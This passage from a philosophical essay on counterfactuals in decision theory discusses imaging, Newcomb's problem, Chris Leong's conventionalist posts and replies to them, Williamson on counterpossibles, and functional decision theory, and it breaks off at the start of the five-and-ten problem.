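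The proof also does not apply directly to counterfactuals, because its first step fails for them. Learning that Kennedy died does not make us certain that he would have died if he had worn body armour. Schwarz (2018) argues in *Subjunctive conditional probability* that three later proofs aimed at counterfactuals also fail. Triviality therefore supports nonfactualism about counterfactuals mainly by making it credible for indicatives. Edgington thinks the two kinds of conditional are too closely related to need different theories, so for her this is a good reason to extend nonfactualism to counterfactuals.

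### Imaging

Lewis also found a rule that does give the probability of Stalnaker's conditional, and called it imaging. When we condition on A, we discard the worlds where A is false and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. When we image on A, we move the probability of each world where A is false to the closest world where A is true, and worlds where A is already true keep what they had. If Pᴬ stands for the probabilities after imaging on A, then for any possible A,

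P(A □→ C) = Pᴬ(C)

The proof uses Stalnaker's semantics, on which A □→ C is true at a world if C is true at the closest A-world to it. The conditional is therefore true at exactly those worlds whose probability ends up in worlds where C is true.

To apply this to Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is 99% reliable either way.

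| World | Act | Opaque box | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | One box | Million | 0.495 |
| w₂ | One box | Empty | 0.005 |
| w₃ | Both boxes | Million | 0.005 |
| w₄ | Both boxes | Empty | 0.495 |

To image on taking one box, we move the probability of w₃ and w₄ to the closest worlds in which one box is taken. If the closest world is the one with the same box contents, w₃ goes to w₁ and w₄ goes to w₂, which gives the million a probability of 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5. If the closest world is instead the one with the same forecast accuracy, w₃ goes to w₂, because the forecast is wrong in both, and w₄ goes to w₁, because it is right in both. The million then has a probability of 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99. We can do the same for taking both boxes.

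| What the closest world keeps | Million, supposing one box | Million, supposing both | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the box | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Accuracy of the forecast | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Both rules fit the definition of imaging, which favours neither. Schwarz assumes that we hold the actual contents fixed when we suppose that the agent takes one box, but he says that a full account would have to explain why.

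EDT gives the same figures as the second row, but only because the predictor is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take both. If it were always right about those who take one box and right about 98% of those who take both, the probability of the million conditional on taking one box would be 1, while imaging that holds the forecast's accuracy fixed would still give 0.99.

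Simple imaging suits a realist, because the agent's confidence under the supposition always equals the probability of some proposition. But it requires a single closest world, so anyone who knew every fact would also know how an untossed coin would have landed. Peter Gärdenfors removed this requirement in 1982 by letting us divide a world's probability among several others. We can move half of it to worlds where the coin lands heads and half to worlds where it lands tails.

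An agent who supposes in this way can be 50% confident of heads even if she knows every fact. No proposition has that probability for her, since she is certain whether each one is true. Lewis used this kind of reasoning to show that only a conditional like Stalnaker's can always match a method of revising beliefs. A believer in counterfacts will answer that the agent does not know every fact until she knows how the coin would have landed. But for anyone who rejects counterfacts, this is a better argument than the argument from triviality, because it directly shows that confidence under a counterfactual supposition need not be confidence in a proposition.

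### Deciding by supposition

James Joyce built CDT on supposition in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). He treats a person's beliefs under a supposition as a general kind of conditional belief, which includes both ordinary conditional probability and causal supposition. If P(C // A) is the agent's credence in C on the causal supposition that she does A, the value of the act is

U(A) = Σ P(C // A) · u(C)

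and EDT uses P(C | A) in the same place. Fusco illustrates the difference with a watch. Someone who does not know how rich she is learns that she owns a Rolex and not a Timex, and becomes more confident that she is rich. If she instead supposes that she brings it about that she has a Rolex, she should become less confident, because a Rolex costs far more.

Joyce's formula lets a causalist make decisions without settling whether counterfactuals are true or false. She still faces Elga's proof, which covers any single rule for supposing, and must still say what to hold fixed when she supposes an act. Schwarz shows that Lewis's average over dependency hypotheses is a form of generalised imaging. Consider a world where the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. If each hypothesis specifies what is in the box, supposing that she takes one box moves that world's probability to worlds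 where she takes one box and it is empty. By choosing the hypotheses, the causalist therefore also chooses which worlds count as close.

Evidentialists avoid this choice. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey evaluated acts using only the agent's utilities and her probabilities for acts and outcomes. To evaluate taking one box, she ignores w₃ and w₄ and calculates 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99. She does not ask what would have happened in those worlds if she had acted differently. Ahmed also thinks a decision theory needs nothing more. On his view, causal beliefs matter to a choice only through what they imply about the evidence acts provide.

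Following EDT differs from deciding by the backtracking reading. The woman who wants a dry walk can see that it is raining, so her probability for rain given that she goes out is close to 1. EDT therefore gives the common-sense answer that she should stay in. She needs no rule about closeness to stop her from supposing that the weather is dry.

EDT assigns no value to an act the agent is certain she will not perform, because the conditional probability is undefined. An evidentialist can reply that such an act is no longer a real option, though the agent might still want to know whether she was right to rule it out. Even if decision theory can do without counterfactuals, people also use them to explain events and assign blame, and may still need them there. Nonfactualism does not lead to EDT, since in Newcomb's problem a nonfactualist who holds the contents of the opaque box fixed when she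 supposes each act will take both boxes.

### Embedding, disagreement and hindsight

Sentences without truth values are hard to build into larger ones. Adams's rule requires a probability conditional on the antecedent, but in "if the vase would break if we dropped it, we should wrap it", the antecedent is itself a counterfactual, which on his view has no truth value. Lewis objected that this approach wastes what we already know about how the truth of a compound sentence depends on its parts. *Tenable conditionals* remarks that the approach makes the conditional "an orthographic accident". Edgington accepts that without truth we lose a ready-made theory of embedded conditionals and can no longer define a valid argument as one that preserves truth.

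On Adams's alternative account, an argument is valid if the uncertainty of its conclusion can never exceed the combined uncertainty of its premises. Paraphrase helps with some embedded conditionals. For "if A had happened, then if B had happened, C would have happened", we can suppose A and B together. The sentence about the vase seems to mean that we should wrap it if it is fragile. But a nonfactualist who says this cannot explain fragility as the fact that the vase would break if dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that explanation as the historical starting point for work on dispositions. And "either he would have helped if you had asked, or she would have" has no obvious paraphrase. This is a serious problem, because speakers understand new compounds of this kind without working out a separate rule for each.

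People can sometimes disagree even when there is no fact for them to disagree about. In an example Edgington takes from Gibbard, there are three suspects, X, Y and Z, and X is guilty. One investigator has ruled out Y and believes that if X didn't do it, Z did. Another has ruled out Z and believes that if X didn't do it, Y did. Neither has made a mistake, and they would learn that X did it if they pooled their evidence.

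Disagreements about counterfactuals are usually different. If one person says that you would have got a shock if you had touched a wire, and another denies it, a circuit tester can show who was right. Edgington explains this by saying that there can be an objective chance of a shock given that you touch the wire, and that both people are trying to match it. Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, appeals to an expert who reasons faultlessly and always knows as much about the world as anyone could at the time. On his account, the probability of a counterfactual is the credence one expects this expert to have in its consequent given its antecedent.

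Hájek (2014) objects to Edgington's view that counterfactuals have probabilities but no truth values. If the 90% in the bag example is not the probability that something is true, what is it the probability of? Edgington can answer that it is the probability of a spot on the supposition that you picked a red ball, and she doubts that even God could know whether that ball would have had a spot. But if chances determine which degree of confidence is correct, her view is close in practice to Lewis's, since he also lets chances guide choices. The difference matters more when two people agree about all the chances but still suppose differently, as they may in Newcomb's problem. A nonfactualist can call this a disagreement about how to reason, but must then explain what makes one way of reasoning better.

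Hindsight is a problem for Adams's original rule. In one of Edgington's examples, her car breaks down on the way to the airport and she misses her flight. She tells the mechanic that if she had caught the plane, she would be halfway to Paris. He has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that she would be dead. He seems to be right, although the crash was a rare chance event that nobody could have predicted. As with Morgenbesser's coin, we hold fixed a later event that the supposed act would not have influenced.

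Edgington therefore amends the rule to use the chance of C, at a time when A was still possible, given A and any later facts that causally affect C but are causally independent of A. If the chance of a crash was one in a million, her chance of dying in a crash, given that she caught the plane, was about the same. Given also that the plane crashed, her chance of dying was close to 1.

A realist may say that the mechanic discovered a counterfactual fact. Edgington can reply that the mechanic discovered only that the plane had crashed. She also explains why people judge such cases with hindsight. A friend who is surprised to see her can reason that she must have missed the plane, because she would be dead if she had caught it. But Edgington admits that if someone had said beforehand, for no good reason, "if you catch the plane, you will be killed", we would be inclined to say afterwards that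 they were right. We could not mean that the prediction matched the chances at the time. A nonfactualist can say that we endorse the prediction because we now know about the crash, though it would be simpler to call it true.

In Newcomb's problem, the amended rule favours taking both boxes. The forecast is causally independent of the choice, so we hold the contents of the box fixed even if we start from the chances before the forecast. Another nonfactualist could instead hold the predictor's accuracy fixed and take one box. Nonfactualists cannot defend either rule by saying that it matches the counterfactual facts, so they need another reason for it, such as how well people do when they reason that way.

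## Social convention in the description of a decision problem

Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on the online forum LessWrong, considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see the money. In *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, posted in November 2019, he calls the counterfactuals in that version largely a matter of convention. If he is right, readers who disagree about what the agent would get by choosing differently may just have different habits of reading puzzles.

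### A million in plain view

Leong states the problem in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*. One box contains $1,000. The other is transparent and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent entered the room, a perfect predictor forecast what she would do if she saw the million. If it predicted that she would take only the transparent box, it put the million in that box, and otherwise it left the box empty. The agent now sees the million and can take that box alone or both boxes.

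If the predictor were very reliable but not perfect, CDT and EDT would each favour taking both boxes. The agent can see the money, so she is certain that it is there whatever she does, and taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. Yet most people who would take both on seeing the million find an empty box instead.

With a perfect predictor, it is hard even to ask what she would get by taking both, because three assumptions together imply that she won't:

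- She sees the million.
- The million is there only if the forecast was that she would take one box on seeing it.
- The predictor is perfect.

To imagine her taking both boxes, we have to give up at least one of these, and her winnings depend on which.

| Assumption we give up | What happens if she takes both | She gets |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the million | The transparent box is empty | $1,000 |
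| The million is there only if the forecast was one box | The predictor foresees her choice but fills the box anyway | $1,001,000 |
| The predictor is perfect | The predictor makes a mistake | $1,001,000 |

Taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it is the better choice if we give up the assumption that she sees the million, and the worse choice if we give up either of the others. Goodman's match example raises the same difficulty, since logic does not determine which truth to give up.

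Leong thinks readers usually weaken the assumption that the agent sees the million. They allow that the agent looking at a full box may exist only in the predictor's simulation, and still regard this as the same problem. He writes that "what counts as the same problem is really just a matter of social convention". He argues that nobody can prove mathematically what an ambiguous problem means, so anyone who tries to interpret one ends up studying how people read.

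### Erasing information

Leong had earlier proposed a method for such cases, which he called erasure. In Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), he objects that causalists imagine an agent who is the kind of person to make one choice until the moment when she "magically" makes another. He prefers to imagine a different agent with a history that fits her choice. If only one choice fits what we know about the agent and her situation, we have nothing to compare it with, so we must first forget something. In the problem with the visible million, the method works like this:

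1. Erase the information about which choice the agent will make.
2. Erase the information that she sees the million, because it implies that she will take one box.
3. Consider every agent who fits what remains. Those who take one box see the million and get it. Those who take both see an empty box and get $1,000.
4. Recommend taking one box, since those who take it do better.

His charge of inconsistency is too strong if he means contradiction. On Lewis's account, an agent who suddenly acts out of character belongs to a possible world with slightly different laws, which contains no contradiction. Step 2 is also open to dispute. As Leong notes, it widens our concern from the agent who sees the million to the agent at the end of the problem, whatever she saw. A person looking at a million dollars may ask why she should care what happens to people who see an empty box.

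It is also hard to decide how much to erase. Leong imagines that an agent who takes one box will afterwards choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent who takes both will choose between nothing and $10,000,000. If we keep the fact that she prefers more money, she will end up with $1,002,000 by taking one box and $10,001,000 by taking both. If we erase this fact too, some agents who take both will then choose nothing, so taking both has no single payoff. He suggests comparing whole policies instead, each covering all three choices.

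Leong soon came to think that the erasure framing was misleading. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, he argues that when we solve the problem with the visible million, we replace "she sees a full box" with "she sees a full box, or the predictor simulates her seeing one". We already knew about the simulation, so this is nearly the same as dropping the assumption, but people more readily accept that replacing it leaves the problem unchanged. In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, he says that he no longer endorses the erasure model.

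### What readers learn from the wording

Leong's comparison of sentences leads to another criticism of erasure. If readers can tell from the wording which facts hold whatever the agent chooses, they may have nothing to erase. If they can't, the puzzle is ambiguous, and the remedy is to clarify it.

Two of his pairs of sentences, about the word "always" and about the perfect predictor, came up earlier. When the agent can see the million, readers' answers about what she would get by taking both boxes can differ by $1,000,000 depending on how the predictor is described. If they read that the predictor is perfect, they will probably imagine that the box would be empty if she took both, so she would get only $1,000. If they read only that this forecast will be correct, they may suppose that taking both would have made it wrong and brought her $1,001,000.

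*Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* gives other examples, about the contents of a box and the rules of a game. If a writer states only that the box holds $1 million, it is unclear whether it would still hold the money if the agent chose differently. If the writer first explains that the box holds either nothing or $1 million, and then adds that this time it holds the million, readers infer that it could have been empty, because the explanation would be pointless if the writer had only the actual case in mind. When a writer begins "The game works as follows", readers assume that the rules stay the same whatever the player does, because decision problems are normally about winning within a game.

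These observations are plausible, but readers also use what they know about causes in the story. Even without the word "always", few would imagine that the $1,000 disappears when the agent takes both boxes, because nothing connects that money with her choice. The predictor connects the million with her choice, so the wording matters more for the million.

A reader commenting on the post denied that the sentences in each pair differ. He argued that there is only one world, so nothing "could have been", and some of the sentences just sound more confused than others. Leong largely shared this intuition but thought people can still construct a meaningful, though not unique, notion of a counterfactual. The sentences do seem to differ in practice. An engineer building the game would need to know what the machine should do with players who choose differently, which "the first box always contains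 $1000" specifies and "the first box contains $1000" may not.

### Conventions about stories

Lewis gave a demanding definition in *Convention* (1969) that can be used to test whether these habits of reading are conventions. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if nearly everyone follows it and expects the others to, and each person prefers to follow it given that the others do. There must also be an alternative that they would have preferred to follow if nearly everyone had followed that instead. All of this must be common knowledge in the group. In one of his examples, the telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents adopted the practice of having the original caller ring back. Having the other person ring back would have worked equally well if everyone had known to do it that way.

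Habits of reading puzzles fit this definition quite well. A writer and her readers want to think about the same situation, and it matters little which words they use to identify it. They could have used "perfect predictor" to mean one whose forecasts are in fact always correct, without implying anything about choices that nobody makes. Gibbard and Harper used "infallible" in this way.

A rule for supposing an act does not fit Lewis's definition of a convention when a person uses it to decide what to do. A castaway alone on an island who finds unfamiliar berries could reason that she would eat them only if they were safe, so if she ate them, they would be safe. This reasoning may kill her, and it would be no better if everyone else reasoned that way. She has nobody to coordinate with, but she still has a good reason to hold the chemistry of the berries fixed when she supposes that she eats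 them. Holding it fixed may be useful, or even built into human minds, without being a convention in Lewis's sense.

A convention about what a story stipulates is therefore different from a convention about what is true in the situation once we have specified it. A dispute between Leong and one of his readers illustrates this. The reader wrote a small program to show that taking both boxes is a consistent outcome of the problem with the visible million. Leong replied that the reader still had to justify it as the correct version of the puzzle, because the puzzle is usually about someone who sees a full box, not someone who either sees one or has a simulation that does. He did not claim that the program contained an error, and the reader then agreed that they had no real disagreement.

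Suppose we accept the reader's version. The predictor tests how the agent would respond to a full box, and the agent follows one of four rules.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | What the predictor does | The agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one | Takes both | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | Leaves it empty | $0 |
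| Takes both | Takes both | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |

Convention may have helped us choose this version, but anyone who understands it can work out the same payoffs, whatever their reading habits. It also settles that if someone pushed the agent's hand towards both boxes after the predictor had put the million there, she would get $1,001,000. A two-boxer and a one-boxer can agree on all this and still disagree about whether the agent should compare rules or movements of her hand, a question that no convention about the story has answered.

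A conventionalist might say that if our conventions had been different, the agent would have got a different amount by taking both. Iris Einheuser's *Counterconventional Conditionals* (2006) distinguishes two ways of reading conditionals of this kind. An example is the claim that if astronomers had not changed their definition of "planet", Pluto would still be a planet. The claim is false if we use our own definition to describe the imagined case, because Pluto would have had the same size and orbit, but true if we use the definition that astronomers have in that case.

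Suppose that readers had used "perfect predictor" in Gibbard and Harper's way. If we let that usage decide which situation the words describe, the agent might have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. But if we keep the situation that our own words describe, the transparent box would have been empty and she would have got $1,000. Some conventions do change the result even when we keep the described situation fixed. If people drove on the other side of the road, it would be dangerous to drive on this one, because we would be driving into oncoming traffic. But how readers use words doesn't affect what is in a box. To establish conventionalism about counterfactuals themselves, Leong would have to show that what the agent would get varies with convention even after we have fixed what the words describe, and his pairs of sentences don't show this.

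### Good decisions

Leong himself raised the objection that what counts as a good decision surely isn't a matter of convention alone. This objection is easy to answer for conventions about stories. If two groups of readers understand a puzzle differently, they are considering different situations, and the best act may differ between them, just as "Should I take the next train?" has different answers at different stations.

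The objection is more serious if convention also determines what would happen in a fully described situation. Leong promised to deal with this later and meanwhile referred readers to a comment by Abram Demski, another writer on the forum, about how probabilities are partly subjective and partly objective. Two people with different evidence may reasonably assign different probabilities to rain, but anyone who assigns it 70% must assign 30% to dry weather. Demski has suggested that counterfactuals are subject to similar constraints, such as that supposing what you actually did should yield what actually happened.

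This constraint is reasonable and follows from one of Stalnaker's conditions on the closest world, but it gives little help with a choice. If the agent in fact takes one box and gets the million, the constraint implies that she would get the million by taking one box, but nothing about what she would get by taking both. It is compatible with every row of the table of assumptions.

In *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation*, Leong offers a reason for preferring one row. He begins with a student deciding whether to study or go to the beach. She believes in determinism, concludes that her exam result is already fixed, and sees no point in studying. Leong answers that whether she studies is also fixed, and that this partly determines her result. She makes only one choice in the world as it is, which he calls "raw reality". To say that she has a choice at all, we must add imagined alternatives,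 which gives what he calls "augmented reality".

Leong argues that these alternatives need not share our past, because people construct them. If we imagine a different choice, it is natural to adjust the past so that the choice follows from it by the actual laws. The predictor then makes a different forecast, and taking one box gives the larger payoff. This does not require backward causation, since we work backwards only when constructing each imagined history, and within it causes still come before their effects.

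The argument shows that we may imagine different pasts, but not that an agent should do so when she chooses. If she is free to construct alternatives with a different past, she also seems free to construct ones with the same past and a small miracle. Leong appeals to the feeling that something inconsistent with our laws could not have happened. A causalist can share that feeling about physics and still think that, when an agent chooses, it matters more to hold fixed what she cannot influence.

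### A circle in the justification

In June 2021, Leong moved from conventions to usefulness. He now argued that counterfactuals are an intrinsic part of how people make sense of the world, and that it would be inaccurate to call them purely a human invention, because evolution has shaped us so that they have some basis in reality. He asked why people don't construct crazy ones. Someone could suppose that the world would explode if he published a blog post, or fill in the imagined future with random events. Leong's answer was that people who reasoned in this way would expect to do badly. He then noticed that this answer seems to lead in a circle:

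1. People construct counterfactuals as tools, so to justify one way of constructing them, we must show that it is useful.
2. To show that it is useful, we compare agents who use it with agents who use some other way.
3. To compare them, we ask how each kind of agent would do in a range of possible situations, most of which will never occur.
4. To answer, we must decide which situations are possible and what would happen in them.
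5. We can decide this only by using some way of constructing counterfactuals, which is what we were trying to justify.

Someone might consider only two worlds possible, our own and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. A decision theory built for those two worlds will look excellent when judged by how agents would do in them. Leong concluded that an agent who starts with a particular set of possible worlds will generally approve of agents who use the same set.

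Leong accepted the circle, on the grounds that all justification either goes in a circle or stops somewhere without support. He compared his view with Immanuel Kant's view that the mind imposes basic concepts such as space, time and causation on experience. But Leong wanted his starting points to be open to revision by evidence, since Einstein's physics had overturned much of what Kant thought certain about space and time.

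Lewis's definition of convention leads to a similar circle. Under this definition, a convention must have an alternative that people would have preferred to follow if the others had followed it, which is a counterfactual. Anyone who explains all counterfactuals as conventions in Lewis's sense therefore has to use a counterfactual to explain what a convention is.

Leong's argument that people construct counterfactuals is weaker than his account of the circle. He rejects Lewis's view that other possible worlds exist just as ours does, and infers that counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction. But many realists also reject Lewis's view, and think that causal structure or objective chances in our own world make counterfactuals true. There can also be a fact about something even if our justification for beliefs about it is circular. For example, we cannot justify expecting the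 future to resemble the past without relying on past experience, yet there is a fact about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

Some ways of supposing also recommend that an agent use a different one. *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, which Leong posted in July 2022, discusses Stephen Casper's argument that questions in decision theory are about which source code an agent should run. Casper imagines someone outside the universe who uses CDT to choose a program for an agent inside it. If the predictor will examine the program, installing one that takes one box causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box. CDT therefore recommends a program that follows functional decision theory, a rival theory in which an agent chooses as if she were determining the result of a calculation that the predictor also performs.

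Leong asks why we should trust this recommendation if we have just concluded that CDT is mistaken. He answers that we have to start reasoning from somewhere, and can adjust our principles and judgments until they fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. If we can do this, the circle is less confining than he had suggested, because someone can start with one way of supposing and find reasons to replace it. But a causalist can also keep her way of supposing. She can install a program that takes one box because installing it will bring in a million, and still think that the program chooses wrongly once the money is there.

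### A prize and a reply

On 1 January 2022, Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea that counterfactuals make sense only to someone who already reasons with them. That April, he announced the winner, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, by a user called tailcalled. The post disputes part of Leong's argument, claiming that people make counterfactuals up but that causation is real.

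According to tailcalled, the way entropy has risen is part of why the universe looks as if it began in a particular state and developed from there by causal laws. We construct a counterfactual by altering part of a model of this causal process, as Pearl does when he cuts an arrow. The altered model is our invention, but we use it to learn about causes that would be there without us. A realist who relies on causal structure can accept nearly all of this, but would add that once we have chosen where to cut, the causes determine the result, so the counterfactual is true or false.

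Evolution gives tailcalled a way to avoid some of the circularity. Many organisms with slightly different genes actually live, and some leave more offspring than others, so we don't have to imagine how an organism with different genes would do. We can replace "agents would do better if they reasoned causally" with "agents who reasoned causally had more offspring, so there are now more of them". This describes what happened, without using a counterfactual as justification. However, tailcalled finds the causal description more enlightening and admits that it may bring back some circularity.

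The post also sketches a proof that the best program to install would act as if it followed CDT. Suppose a designer must choose between two programs that behave identically, except that in some situations only one of them does what CDT recommends. CDT selects the acts that lead to the highest expected utility. The program that follows it more often therefore has a higher expected utility for the designer. The argument needs three assumptions:

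- The program affects the world only through its outputs. If its code is public, for example, others can read it and predict what it will do.
- It has unlimited computing power, because applying CDT exactly would take an enormous amount of calculation.
- The designer cares only about the consequences of installing it.

None of these assumptions is realistic, as tailcalled says. The assumption about outputs matters most here, because it excludes Newcomb's problem. When a predictor has read the code, the program affects what is in the box before it produces any output, and tailcalled accepts that CDT can fail in that case. Without such predictors, one-boxers and two-boxers have much less to disagree about, so the proof cannot settle their dispute.

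The proof also begins with a designer who asks what would happen if she installed each program. Someone who accepts this one comparison has a reason to build an agent that makes many more, which is roughly how tailcalled presents the result. This reduces the circularity, since the designer needs only a few counterfactuals at the start, but it does not show how she could start with none.

### Measuring performance

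A reader of *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* objected that we must already have a decision theory to decide whether one decision theory outperforms another. Caspar Oesterheld makes a similar argument in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, which Leong cites to support his claim about circularity.

Suppose 100 people take one box in the original Newcomb's problem and 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 in each group. The people who take one box win $990,000 on average, and those who take both win $11,000. If we measure performance by these averages, taking one box is far better. But we could instead ask how much each person would have won by making the other choice with the same box contents. By this measure, each of the 200 people does $1,000 better by taking both. An evidentialist will consider the averages the fair test, while a causalist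 will prefer the comparison with the contents fixed, each applying her own theory to the group.

Of these measures, evolution selects for average results, because it depends on how many offspring each kind of creature actually has. If predictors had regularly left food for our ancestors in boxes, those disposed to take one box would have eaten better and become more common. A causalist could accept this and keep her view, because having more offspring does not show that a creature chose well, any more than being born to rich parents does.

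But the two measures agree about most bad ways of supposing. The castaway who assumes that any berry she eats will be safe does badly by both, and so does a person who never publishes anything for fear that the world will explode. Usefulness can therefore rule out the crazy counterfactuals that worried Leong, even if the way we measure it is not neutral. The measures disagree when someone has predicted the choice, as with the visible million. People who would respond to seeing the million by taking one box leave with $1,000,000, and people who would take both usually leave with $1,000. But anyone who is looking at the million would get $1,000 more by taking both.

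## Choices that are logically impossible for the agent

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is a computer program with no random element, and that it takes only the transparent box when it sees the million. Its code and input determine its output, just as 6,288 and 1,048 determine their sum. It is therefore logically impossible for the same code to take both boxes on the same input.

Under physical determinism, a different past or a small miracle could still have led to a different act. But neither could make a fixed program return an answer that it does not return. A cosmic ray could strike the computer and make its arm grab both boxes, and a causalist can suppose something like this while holding the forecast fixed, though the arm's movement would then differ from the code's output. If the predictor has read the code, a one-boxer wants to know what would happen if the code itself returned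 a different answer. A conditional that answers this question is a logical counterfactual, which means its antecedent is logically impossible.

### Conditionals that are always true

On Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true by default if its antecedent is true in no possible world. Stalnaker's absurd world, where everything is true, has the same effect. So if the code in fact takes one box, it is true that it would get $1,001,000 if it took both, and also true that it would get nothing. A program that knew this and followed Gibbard and Harper's formula would have a credence of 1 in each of the four payoffs: $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Because these credences add up to 4 instead of 1, the program would value taking both boxes at $2,002,000, which is more than anyone can win.

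Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends the view that all counterpossibles are true. These are counterfactuals whose antecedents are impossible in any way, including logically. One of his arguments starts from the principle that if A could not hold without C, then C would hold if A did. An impossible A cannot hold at all, so it cannot hold without C, whatever C is. Therefore, A □→ C is true for every C.

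Some counterpossibles seem plainly false, however. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. The conditional "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared" seems false. Williamson thinks it seems so because of a habit that usually serves us well. In his view, we imagine Hobbes alone with his geometry, see that the children would not care, and reject the conditional without considering that his success was impossible.

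Williamson's best evidence comes from proofs in mathematics. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because dividing it by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1. But it would also be composite, because it is larger than p. So if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite. That is absurd, so there is no largest prime. For the proof to work, it seems that all these conditionals must be true, including the one with the absurd consequent. Williamson grants that mathematicians could state the proof without counterfactuals, but he sees nothing wrong with stating it this way.

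Williamson also argues that counterfactuals with impossible antecedents can be informative. Someone who hears from a trusted friend that if Plato had been Socrates, 2 + 2 would be 5 can infer that Plato could not have been Socrates. But a program that inferred in this way that an act was impossible would still lack the information to compare that act with the others. He may be right about what these conditionals mean, but decision theorists would then need another way to suppose an act.

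The main alternative adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, Kocurek and Jerzak describe a standard version in which an impossible world is just a set of sentences that may contradict one another. A counterfactual is true if its consequent is true in all the closest worlds where its antecedent is true, whether or not those worlds are possible. Some counterpossibles can then be false, because there can be a world where the code takes both boxes and finds the million, and another where it takes both and finds nothing.

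The program's choice now depends on which of these worlds is closer, and logic constrains that ranking even less than it constrained Stalnaker's. Kocurek and Jerzak prove that the model supports no special rules of inference for counterfactuals unless further constraints are added. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed ranking impossible worlds partly by how many of their sentences conflict with the relevant background facts. Williamson objects that counting sentences is unlikely to give a useful measure when worlds contain infinitely many of them. Even if it did, someone would still have to say whether the background facts include the contents of the box or the accuracy of the forecast.

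### Choosing the output of a function

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases a decision theory on logical counterfactuals. It treats an agent's choice as the output of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. To compare acts, she supposes that the function returns each one in turn, changes everything that depends on the function to match, and holds everything else fixed.

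Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between two systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence" and explain it with calculators. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7,336 because they compute the same function. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like a second calculator working on the same sum. When the agent supposes that her decision function returns "one box", she therefore also supposes that the predictor foresaw this. Taking one box has a much higher expected payoff on this supposition, as it does under evidential decision theory.

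However, functional decision theory can differ from EDT about smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of that problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The lesion contains no model of how the agent decides, so she holds her risk of cancer fixed and smokes, as she would under CDT. An agent following functional decision theory therefore takes a correlation into account if it arises because something computes her decision, but not if it is merely statistical.

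The theory differs from both CDT and EDT in a case that Derek Parfit devised. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Once the agent is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so CDT and EDT both tell her to keep the money. If she knows this about herself, she cannot honestly promise to pay. Suppose that death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the driver is equally accurate about people who will pay and people who won't:

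U(pay) = 0.99·(−1,000) + 0.01·(−1,000,000) = −10,990

U(refuse) = 0.99·(−1,000,000) + 0.01·0 = −990,000

Under functional decision theory, she should pay even after she has arrived. For the same reason, an agent who can see the million should take only one box.

These calculations require the agent to work out what would follow if a function returned something it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and call it the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They consider asking instead what would happen if the agent used a different function, but the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her choice, she would have to suppose that the predictor treated her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which again means supposing something impossible.

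They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is helpful for an agent who has not yet worked out her choice, but less so for a program that has read its own code and already worked out its output, because a mathematician who has proved a conjecture no longer treats its falsehood as an open possibility.

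Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper, which she makes to evaluate her options and then discards. They do not claim to describe impossible worlds that exist independently of anyone's reasoning. A nonfactualist could accept this. But one agent's notes could change the forecast while another's keep it, and the theory must include a reason for preferring the first.

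A correspondent quoted in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggests that functional decision theory may be a way of specifying problems that contain good predictors, rather than a rival theory of rational choice. On this view, we specify the problem by intervening on the function's output, and standard methods then give the right answer. We can draw a causal model in which the output has arrows to both the act and the forecast. This model avoids contradiction only because it leaves out the function's definition, which already fixes the output. It shows what changes when we set the output, but we had to decide what depends on the output before we could draw the arrows.

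### The five-and-ten problem

A program might avoid impossible suppositions by relying only on what it can prove. It could treat "if A, then C" as a material conditional, which is true whenever A is false or C is true, and choose the act with the best provable payoff. This method can fail, as the five-and-ten problem shows.

A program can take either $5 or $10. It first searches for a proof of this statement, which we can call S: "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If it finds a proof, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Since the $10 is really there, S looks false, and we would expect the search to fail. Suppose, though, that the search is long enough to find any proof that matters here. Then we can reason as follows:

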